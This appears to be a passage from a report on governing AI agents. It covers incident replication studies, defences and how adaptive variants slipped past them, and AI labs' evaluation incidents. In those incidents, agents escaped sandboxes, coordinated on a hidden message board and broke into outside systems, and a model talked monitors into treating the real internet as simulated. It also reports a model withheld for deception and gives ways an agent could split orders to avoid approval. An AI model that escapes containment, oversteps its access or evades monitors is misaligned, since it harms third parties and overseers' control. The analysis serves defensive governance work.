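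Rollback restores a saved state. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes automatic snapshots of an app's code, files, conversation with the agent and connected databases. According to Replit, rolling back the code doesn't restore the production database, or vice versa, so a user who wants both from the same moment has to restore each separately. The AWS and SANS guidance also recommends keeping backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach, since otherwise the agent could delete the backup along with the data. Rollback can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger, and a refund that has reached someone's bank account may be hard to recover.

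A stop control suspends an agent in response to a signal, such as an error rate or an unusual run of refunds. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend automatic circuit breakers, which act when the signal crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person. As well as revoking the agent's credentials, they would block its outgoing connections, disable its tools and restrict its access to data. They also advise collecting at least 30 days of an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the rules that detect odd behaviour. Help Net Security points out that the riskiest agents are running during that month. Even a well-tuned breaker acts only after something unusual has begun, which may be too late if a single command deletes a database.

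### Testing what caused an incident

SaaStr's account attributes the incident to several causes, and one incident can't show which of them mattered. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built a system called ROGUE-AI to test such explanations by experiment. It collected 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and compared each with the most detailed source available. This confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after corrections. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were eligible, mainly because an action the agent chose had caused the harm.

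ROGUE-AI then built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Each is an offline copy of the situation with invented data, and nearly all have at least one matched control. The matched control keeps the task and whatever made the harmful action attractive, but removes the hazard that the report blames. The researchers define the hazard's effect on a given model as

effect = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without the hazard).

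Ordinary code checks the final files, payments or messages for harm. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 without it, so the hazard raised the rate by about 18 percentage points. Across five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and at most 1% without it.

Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications, including those where only older or weaker models made the mistake and those that worked only after the researchers revised them. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications (53%). Statistical tests supported the cause blamed for the harm in 32 of those.

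In the Replit replication, a user reports a broken search while a code freeze is in force. The project's tests rebuild the table of executives in the same database the live app uses, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix erases 1,206 live records. Models did this in about half of the sessions, and in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. The rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna erased the records in none of its 66 sessions, GPT-5.6-sol in none of three, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of three, so Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash presumably account for most of the deletions.

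SaaStr, however, described an agent that issued destructive commands after its queries came back empty, not one that ran a careless test. The replication shows that sharing a database with the live app is dangerous even when an agent does something routine, but it doesn't establish why Replit's agent acted as it did.

The researchers assigned each eligible incident a root cause, choosing the one closest to the agent's decision when several applied.

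| Root cause | Incidents (of 199) | Harm rate in replications, lowest to highest of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions in untrusted content, as in prompt injection | 82 | 0–28% |
| Took a high-impact step that nothing limited | 27 | 29–44% |
| Left the scope of its task | 27 | 21–45% |
| Acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 | 17–21% |
| Used a malicious or altered tool | 21 | 49–73% |
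| Broke an explicit rule | 8 | 0–30% |
| Made up facts that someone relied on | 6 | 0–20% |
| Made an error worse while trying to recover | 2 | 0–17% |
| Gave in to persuasion in conversation | 1 | 0% |

Prompt injection leads the list mainly because researchers demonstrate it so often. It accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks researchers demonstrated on products, but only two of the 72 incidents that caused real harm. Of those 72 incidents, 62 had no attacker, 23 involved an agent acting on the wrong target, and 21 involved an agent taking high-impact steps without any limit.

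Replications without an attacker also caused more harm than prompt-injection replications on all five models. But malicious tools caused more harm than any other root cause, and when they are counted as attacks, three of the five models did worse with an attacker than without one.

### How common are incidents without an attacker?

In *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), 34 of the 81 records in which a generative AI agent acted and caused real harm had no attacker. That is 42%, compared with 86% for Wang and colleagues. The full catalogue has 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. Nobody attacked the system in 92 of them, and 87 of those caused real harm.

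The two groups' percentages probably differ because they collected different kinds of incidents. Wang and colleagues put attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate category and left out incidents in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted. Neither catalogue is a random sample of agent failures, so neither percentage shows what a typical organisation should expect. But both catalogues show that a retailer that defends only against attackers would be unprotected against a large class of real losses.

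The registry can't show which controls work. Its sources don't report how the controls performed in 390 of the 487 records, and Kumar and colleagues could not establish the agent's tool access in any of them. Organisations also seldom publicise cases where a control worked. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest because their employer sells agent-security products.

### Which defences worked in the replications

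Wang and colleagues reran about half of their replications with defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. They also wrote adaptive variants, in which the same harmful action took a different form to get past the defence. The totals below combine the results for all five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions in adaptive variants |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
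| Checks on tools, such as allowlists, scoped credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The defences ran on different replications, so the table doesn't compare them fairly. Data-flow tracking did well where the researchers chose to apply it, but that doesn't mean it would have protected SaaStr's database. The adaptive results are more informative about tool checks. For example, one check scanned outgoing messages for account balances but let the same balances through in an attachment.

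Checking exactly what the user had approved worked better than checking its name. In one replication, someone changed a tool after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it applied to a digital fingerprint of the tool's description, which software compared at every call.

The perfect score for confirmation needs the most caution, because the simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for and never got tired. A real person who sees hundreds of requests may stop reading them. Real users also ask for harmful steps without realising they are harmful. For example, a developer who had asked Replit's agent to fix a bug and test the fix would probably approve the tests.

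Confirmation also had an uneven effect on useful work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, 18 of 27 with data-flow tracking and 94 of 234 with no defence. The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than with no defence, though this comparison again used different replications.

### Warning the agent about the hazard

Many of the agents that caused harm seem not to have recognised the danger. The researchers used GPT-5.6-sol to review 164 harmful sessions. In 64 of them, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard, but it never named the hazard before acting.

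Wang and colleagues therefore tested warnings on the replications that each model failed most often, where harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions. After every tool output, they added a note that stated the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests drop the production database. Harm fell to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to no more than 62% for the other models. An unrelated note of the same length left harm at 83% to 98%, so the reduction came from the warning's content. A note that stated the hazard without its consequence left harm at 58% to 82%, and one that repeated the user's rule left it at 67% to 80%.

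The experiment helps explain why eleven warnings did so little at SaaStr. The warnings told the agent not to change anything, but not that the test data and the live data were the same. Even the full warning is a weak control for some models. In 22 of the 49 harmful DeepSeek-V4-Flash sessions that the researchers analysed, the model recognised the hazard and took the harmful step anyway. Separate credentials would have protected the data whether or not the model recognised the danger.

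### How far to trust ROGUE-AI

AI agents did most of the work in this study, including finding reports, labelling incidents and building and reviewing the replications. One of the researchers checked 30 labelled incidents and agreed with the attacker and root-cause labels in all of them. Another model, which relabelled the 72 real-harm incidents without seeing the original labels, agreed less often. It gave the same answer on whether there was an attacker in 66 incidents and on the root cause in 55. The finding that most of these incidents had no attacker would hold despite some labelling errors, but the ranking of wrong targets above unlimited authority might not, because the difference was only 23 incidents to 21.

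A different model also rebuilt 11 incidents from their records. Harm occurred at similar rates, in 11 of 30 sessions with its versions and 11 of 33 with the originals. Yet the two sets matched in only 6 of the 11 cases on whether the incident repeated. The overall rates therefore seem more reliable than the result for any single incident.

Most replications ran in simplified environments with the researchers' own agent software. The researchers also ran ten in two commercial coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, and got similar results. In seven of the successful replications, the experimental controls differed from the incident in other ways besides the hazard, which may have inflated the measured effect. Newer models may also do better: Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on a subset of 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the five original models.

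### Choices that a control can't make

A permission system enforces whatever access someone has entered. One incident that Wang and colleagues replicated was an AWS outage, which news reports blamed on a coding agent that deleted and recreated an environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both explanations can be true, because the software could not detect that the agent had more access than its task warranted.

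Someone must also decide whose permissions the refund agent uses. An agent that acts for the customer shouldn't see the internal risk flags on the account, but one that acts for the retailer may need them. An access system can implement either policy or split the work between two agents, but the choice requires a judgement about fraud, privacy and service quality.

The retailer also has to choose how many good requests it will refuse in order to stop bad ones. Jing's sandbox stopped most of the attacks that the other checks had missed, but it also blocked about one legitimate task in nine. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often people attack the agent, how much damage a successful attack does and who handles the refused tasks. The retailer can't get those figures from a benchmark. Some of the legitimate tasks would not have been blocked if somebody had given the gate and the sandbox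 the same rules about where the agent could write.

People can warn an agent only about hazards they know of. Nobody at SaaStr could have warned the agent about the shared database, because they believed they had two separate databases. After the deletion, Lemkin advised users to be completely sure what data an agent can touch, according to heise online.

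## What happens when nobody answers for a control

Lemkin's advice leaves open who should do the checking and who should repeat it when the agent or its data changes. The case for governance starts with the need to assign this work. Someone has to choose a control's settings, pay for its upkeep, read its alerts and stop the agent when an alert is serious. If any of these jobs is unassigned, a control can work as designed and still not protect the organisation.

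Sometimes a control deteriorates because nobody maintains it. In other cases the control works, but the person who sees the alert has no clear duty to act or doesn't know who is allowed to stop the system.

### Expired certificates at Equifax

A 2017 attack on the credit-reporting company Equifax exposed data on 148 million people. The US House Oversight Committee investigated and called the breach "entirely preventable". It found that Equifax's IT management lacked clear lines of authority, which led to an "execution gap" between developing IT policy and carrying it out.

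Equifax let more than 300 security certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains, according to SecurityWeek's account of the committee's report. A certificate is a digital credential with an end date, and without a valid one a monitoring tool may be unable to inspect encrypted traffic. Equifax had already paid for the monitoring, but by the committee's account nobody was clearly responsible for the routine work of renewing the certificates.

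CyberScoop describes the Equifax breach as a case study in failed IT leadership and software patching. The two are hard to separate, because prompt patching would have strengthened Equifax's technical defences, but it depends on someone learning that a server needs a patch, installing it and checking that it worked. Clearer responsibility for those steps would have helped mainly by getting the servers patched.

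The committee also blamed Equifax's rapid acquisitions, which left it with complicated IT systems. Naming owners for servers doesn't help much if the company has lost track of some of them. The committee's Republicans, who issued the report, were also writing after the breach. Many companies probably had equally muddled lines of authority in 2017, but Congress didn't investigate the ones that avoided a breach.

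### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's case is more informative because its staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the harm. The company was running ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents worked in sandboxes, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. In July 2026, agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

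Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating on an improvised message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

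The same report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) together let readers trace what people at the company knew at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Leaders of the July response still didn't know about the board |
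| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged port scanning, which means probing other machines for ways in. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–6 | A shared internal service crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
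| July 7 | | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| July 11–13 | | Agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected |
| July 19–20 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity with credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluations, connected them to the breach and told Hugging Face |

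Responders had identified the message board on June 27, and by July 5 at least two groups inside the company had noticed it. The monitoring had worked, but the information had not reached the leaders who were handling the July 5 incident and deciding whether to restart.

The on-call staff had evidence that an agent was scanning the network around its sandbox, which is different from attacking the target inside it. The June decision is still easy to understand. Port scanning is roughly what one expects from agents in a hacking test, so the alert could look harmless, and June 27 was a Saturday.

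OpenAI accepts some of the blame, saying that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It wrote in its blog post that early signals "should have" triggered a faster response, but used the slightly milder "could have triggered" in its technical report of the same day.

OpenAI did not end the attack either. Many of the agents' runs terminated early on July 12, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and activity fell. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off access on July 13. OpenAI learned of its own part in the attack a week later.

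Hugging Face also had some trouble with response times. The agents entered its production systems on a Saturday, and it shut them out on the Monday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted detection first revealed the attack, and that severe alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week as one of the fixes. This suggests that weekend cover had been part of the problem.

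### Would stopping the run have prevented the attack?

A better boundary might have prevented the incident at several points. Afterwards, OpenAI removed the shared service from the sandboxes and initially blocked all their outgoing network traffic. If it had done so in May, the agents could not have used the route they did. They might have found another, since they discovered several previously unknown flaws, but they would have had far less to exploit.

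A halt on June 27 would have ended that run two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI would have restarted the evaluations eventually, so the value of stopping depends on what staff would have learned during the pause. In July they closed the route by which agents had gained administrator control, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but nobody leading the work knew that agents were using the service to communicate. Agents had a new board by July 8. If responders had stopped the June run because agents were communicating, they would presumably have addressed the communication before restarting.

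Missing the late-May observation may have done more harm than missing the June alert, which was the focus of news coverage such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, OpenAI was still training the model that later drove the attack, and the model had access to the message board and forbidden access to the internet. In one of the training runs behind that model, agents increasingly shared data with each other without permission. Halting the work in May might therefore have changed the model as well as the environment OpenAI tested it in.

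OpenAI has since tried to make the duty to stop explicit. Its monitoring systems now page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The company is also deciding who may stop a run and who may approve a restart, which suggests that this was unclear when the evaluations resumed on July 7.

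The 30-minute rule might not have stopped the June run. The port scanning was real, so the alert wasn't a false positive in the ordinary sense. But responders could have decided that hacking during a hacking test didn't count as misbehaviour, or that the alert wasn't severe enough for the rule to apply. OpenAI was still working out its severity levels when it published the report. The rule does help when people are unsure, because they now need a reason to let the agents continue.

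A response within half an hour would have been fast enough in June, when OpenAI had two weeks. It would have left less time to spare on July 11, when agents that could run code on one Hugging Face server gained administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI is therefore building a system that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

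The company also says the monitoring it now runs on its models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, though OpenAI improved the monitors with hindsight about this incident. It already had such monitoring elsewhere but hadn't applied it to these evaluations. A page is also only useful if someone acts on it, and on June 27 nobody did.

Someone responsible for the quality of the test might have reduced the agents' reasons to cheat. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. That person could have removed or repaired them without a stronger sandbox or a faster response to alerts.

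### Who checked OpenAI's account?

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and read the agents' messages and reasoning with the help of AI tools. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the three disclosed where they thought redactions mattered.

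Their investigation didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation process or its planned fixes, and they didn't check the claims in its technical report. There is some independent support for the evidence about the agents, but almost all the evidence about the people comes from OpenAI, their employer, which makes it a poor basis for settling why nobody stopped the run. The investigators also admit they worried that their work might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, although they stand by their conclusions.

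According to The Decoder, METR has since asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. It mainly wants to know what motives drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. Investigators could also usefully ask who received each warning and what that person believed they were allowed to do.

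### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the review on July 23, found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day they had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs.

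In each incident, Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the test environment. Claude then gained access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious incident, it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

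Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A duty to stop would have achieved little by itself, because nobody had an alert to act on. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards.

A lack of engineering effort doesn't explain the missing boundary well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide push to strengthen defences, which the company's security team had begun directing in early April. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work.

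But the push overlooked evaluations, especially those that partners ran. The gap was at the boundary between two companies' responsibilities, and each could easily have assumed that the other had checked the connection. Requiring a connection test before each run might have exposed the mistake in minutes. Anthropic now asks partners for this test, proof that each task is solvable, written limits on what the model may attack, and live monitoring that ends a run if the model exceeds those limits.

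### The incident that Anthropic's first review missed

The July review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records to give to METR. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as severe.

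The fourth incident came to light before METR had begun its investigation. Having to meet an ordinary request for a complete set of records was enough to expose a gap in the earlier search. This is one of the clearer examples of governance work finding a failure that a technical search had missed.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Both explanations can be partly right, since the connection should have been closed and the model should have stopped.

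The January incident also suggests giving agents a way to give up and report that a task is broken, a simple control that neither a technical barrier nor a human responder provides. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up even on apparently impossible tasks, and it is now training models to stop safely or ask for help.

People assigned to read alerts may still misjudge them. In a separate case at Anthropic, automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. By the spring, problems were appearing faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, but a reviewer with too many flags will probably still make mistakes.

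Monitors can make a similar mistake. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the July incidents, those that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

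In its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic explains why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what their developers intended. In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

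The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This fits with the evaluation incidents going unnoticed for months, although the review assessed Anthropic's case about catastrophic risk and did not investigate those incidents.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR's separate investigation of the incidents has much wider access, including permission for Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. Neither arrangement makes METR answerable for the models. METR can tell Anthropic that the monitoring is weak, but Anthropic decides whether to stop using a model while it improves the monitoring.

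OpenAI and Anthropic may look worse than their competitors partly because they searched for incidents and published what they found. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* piloted an assessment of the risk from agents that AI companies use internally, and Google and Meta also took part. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of further incidents across all the major companies.

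### A release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within the scope a user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so the decision probably had a real commercial cost.

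A better technical boundary could not easily have replaced the decision to withhold the model. Customers would have connected it to their own email, code and payment systems, each with different permissions, and OpenAI can't inspect them all. The retailer with the refund agent might have set a sound limit on payments and still received a false account of what the agent had done. Withholding the model protected all customers, whether their own controls were weak or strong.

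Stopping was also much easier than it had been on June 27. A release has a date, a set of tests, a standard to meet and senior people who expect to make a decision. The on-call staff in June had an ambiguous alert on a Saturday and no comparable rule about when to stop. By September, the Hugging Face attack had made caution easier to defend inside the company.

But a release gate would not have stopped that attack, because the model behind most of it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The company now plans to test for misalignment throughout a model's life, including in models it uses only internally.

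Nobody can say how much harm the cancellation prevented, since customers never used the model, and the public evidence comes from OpenAI's own description of its tests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit but objects that a private business shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A company that applies its standard voluntarily can relax it when a competitor gets ahead.

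### Does a sound boundary make escalation unnecessary?

An engineer could reply that most of this concerns what to do after a boundary has failed. If the agents had been unable to leave, it wouldn't have mattered who was on call. This can be written as

chance of harm = f × (1 − n × t × s)

where *f* is the chance that the boundary fails, *n* is the chance that someone notices, *t* is the chance that the news then reaches a person who may stop the agent, and *s* is the chance that this person stops it in time. If *f* is zero, nothing inside the brackets matters.

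The figures below are invented, and give the yearly chance that the retailer's refund agent gets past its limits and causes a serious loss.

| Change | f | n | t | s | Chance of serious loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 15.5% |
| Better monitoring | 20% | 99% | 50% | 50% | 15.1% |
| Boundary that fails half as often | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 7.8% |
| Clear duty to report and stop | 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 5.4% |

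With these numbers, better monitoring helps very little because usually nobody acts on the warning. Halving the boundary's failures helps a lot, and a clear duty to stop helps slightly more, though different numbers could reverse that order. If the loss happens in a second, as it can when an agent deletes a database, *s* is close to zero whatever the organisation's rules are, and only the boundary helps.

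Anthropic's incidents support the engineer's view. Closing the connection would have prevented all four, without anyone having to read a transcript at the right moment. But both companies believed the connection was closed. An organisation can't rely on even a sound boundary until someone has checked it, and checking it has to be part of somebody's job.

The reply is weaker in the OpenAI case. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents still got out through unknown flaws. Engineers then repaired the service the agents had misused, and agents were back on the internet within two days of its return. The engineer might fairly object that a sandbox which shares services with other systems was never sound, and a stricter one would probably have held for longer. But OpenAI's estimate of *f* was badly wrong both before and after the repair, and the warnings from May and June were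 the best evidence available of the error. Escalating those warnings was a way to find out that the boundary needed more work.

Some agents also need an opening in the boundary. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an evaluation in which testers had deliberately given it internet access. The refund agent likewise has to be able to pay people. A boundary can limit the amount, but it can't rule out a wrongful payment without making the agent useless.

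A tight boundary makes the duty to stop much easier to carry out. If agents in a sandbox have no legitimate reason to contact any other machine, a single port scan is reason enough to halt the run, and the person on call doesn't have to work out what the agents are trying to do. OpenAI's agents had permission to use a shared service and instructions to hack, so the responders on June 27 had to make a judgement, and they got it wrong.

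## How a written rule becomes an enforced control

OpenAI's responders had to interpret the port scan themselves, partly because they had no clear rule about when such behaviour should end a run. Even with a written rule, someone would still have had to turn it into a software check or a decision assigned to a particular person.

AI governance standards mostly leave each organisation to turn its written rules into enforced controls. They cover management, risk and accountability, but as Koch points out, they don't supply a language for writing policies or a description of the actions an agent can take.

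Koch proposes a five-step method for turning the standard into a control. His example is a procurement agent that searches vendor catalogues, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and asks people for approval. He hasn't tested the method on a working agent, so for now it is mainly useful as a list of questions.

### Koch's five steps

Koch starts by extracting the objective from a standard or an internal policy, for example that access should be authorised and auditable. He then rewrites it as a tuple, which is a list with a fixed place for each item:

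κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, *φ*, *δ*, *ε*, *o*⟩

Here κ is the whole control. Koch fills in its parts for a rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders. The last column below fills them in for his rule that a person must approve any purchase above EUR 5,000.

| Symbol | Meaning | Approved-vendor rule | Large-purchase rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Who acts: a person, an agent or a sub-agent | Procurement agent | Procurement agent |
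| *x* | The type of action | Create a purchase order | Create a purchase order |
| *r* | The protected resource or outside effect | Vendor record | The company's money |
| *φ* | The condition or context | Vendor is on the approved list | Total is above EUR 5,000 |
| *δ* | The decision: allow, deny, escalate, log only or rewrite | Allow if so, otherwise deny | Escalate to a person |
| *ε* | The evidence to keep | Signed record of the decision | Approver's identity, decision and time |
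| *o* | The accountable owner | Procurement | Procurement |

A policy that requires "appropriate approval of large purchases" doesn't specify the threshold, the evidence or the owner, so an engineer who has to code it will have to guess. Koch lists a department as the owner, which is still a bit vague, because a company that wants an answer on a Saturday needs a named person in that department.

In the third step, Koch uses six criteria to score whether software can enforce the rule while the agent runs. He gives fair supplier ranking a low score because "fair" and "contestable" are too open-ended for an automatic check. The last column shows how the criteria apply to that case.

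| Criterion | A runtime check suits a rule when | Fair supplier ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | Someone must prevent the harm before the action | Unfairness may show only over many orders |
| Observability | The necessary facts are available to software beforehand | Important facts may emerge later, such as why a supplier never appeared |
| Determinacy | The rule is crisp | People disagree about what is fair |
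| Judgement | The decision needs little social or ethical judgement | Judgement is most of the work |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | An audit can correct the ranking later |
| Clarity of evidence | A log can show the outcome and who was responsible | One order proves very little |

Koch also asks whether the organisation can tolerate the interruption. He gives no weights or pass mark, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about a borderline rule. The approved-vendor rule is a clear case because the vendor's ID is available before the order goes out, the list shows whether the vendor is approved, and the company may struggle to recover money from a fraudulent supplier.

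Koch then assigns each rule to one or more of four layers. The governance layer contains the rule's intent, owner, thresholds and exceptions. Design-time controls restrict the agent before it starts, for example through its credentials or sandbox. Runtime controls check or pause the agent's actions. The assurance layer consists of logs, audits and incident reviews.

The approved-vendor rule needs work at design time, when engineers limit which vendor directory the agent can use, and at runtime, when software checks the vendor's ID before creating an order. The runtime check depends on the earlier restriction because, if the agent also had a general email account, it could order from an unapproved supplier by writing to them, and the check on purchase orders would never run. For fair ranking, people design the ranking method, audit its results and review the exceptions.

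The last step is to specify the evidence and the owner of every control, which the tuple has already half done.

### What a rule can lose on the way into code

Koch uses the term "policy fidelity" for how well a control preserves the meaning of the original objective. He warns that translating a broad requirement into a control can narrow it to a misleading rule of thumb, and his own examples are easy to narrow in this way.

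The approved-vendor check compares an ID with a list. The company presumably wants to pay only suppliers it has vetted, but if a fraudster persuades a clerk to change an approved vendor's bank details, the ID is still on the list, so the check passes and the fraudster gets the money. An agent can also get around the EUR 5,000 rule by splitting a EUR 9,000 purchase into two orders of EUR 4,500, neither of which needs approval. It might do this even if it isn't trying to avoid approval, just because small orders go through faster. In both cases the log would show no violation.

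Automating the fairness rule could produce a worse result. Someone under pressure to automate it might code it as "obtain three quotes before every order". Software can check that easily, but the agent could collect three quotes each time and always choose the same supplier. The company would then have evidence that its purchasing was fair when it wasn't. Koch counts a badly placed runtime rule as a design failure even if it executes correctly.

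One way to find gaps between a policy and the code that enforces it is to ask the person who wrote the policy to look for actions that the code allows but the policy was meant to prevent. That person knows the rule's purpose but may need an engineer to explain the code.

### Rules about sequences

Each half of the split purchase is within the limit, so the software can catch it only by taking earlier orders into account. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that many of the violations organisations care about also consist of steps that are acceptable on their own. Reading a customer database is harmless and so is sending an email, but reading the database and then emailing an outsider may be a leak.

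They define a policy *j* as a function:

π*ⱼ*(*A*, *Pᵢ*, *s\**, Σ) → [0, 1]

*A* is the agent, together with registered details such as its purpose and owner. *Pᵢ* is the path so far, which consists of the agent's first *i* steps with their inputs and outputs. *s\** is the agent's proposed next action, and Σ is a record shared across all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

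In these terms, ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It ignores *Pᵢ*, so an agent with permissions to read the database and to send email may do both in any order. A written instruction to the agent isn't a case of the function, because it doesn't evaluate or block anything.

One of their example policies guards against leaks. To score a message to an outsider, it takes the highest sensitivity rating of any data the agent has touched so far and divides it by the top of the scale. Suppose customer records rate 4 out of 5. If an agent emails a supplier and then reads the records, the email scores 0. If it reads the records first, the same email scores 0.8, and a company that pauses anything above 0.5 would pause it.

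This policy is too crude for the retailer's refund agent, which reads a customer's account and then replies to the customer on nearly every ticket. The policy would pause almost all of those replies, even one that says only that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday. Data-flow tracking could let replies like that through.

Combining many policies causes another problem. Kaptein and colleagues calculate the chance that an action violates at least one policy as

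*vᵢ* = 1 − ∏*ⱼ*(1 − π*ⱼ*)

If ten policies each give an action a 5% probability of being a violation, the combined probability is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which could block an action that no single policy would have stopped. The paper acknowledges this risk and recommends running new policies in a mode that only logs violations before enforcing them. The formula also treats the violations as independent, so 40% is too high if all ten policies are reacting to the same feature of one email.

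The scores aren't yet real probabilities in practice. Kaptein and Khan are from Kyvvu, which is developing an engine of this kind. Kyvvu treats the scores in its engine as severity ratings because nobody has enough data to calibrate them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* contains no experiments.

### A test of checks that track history

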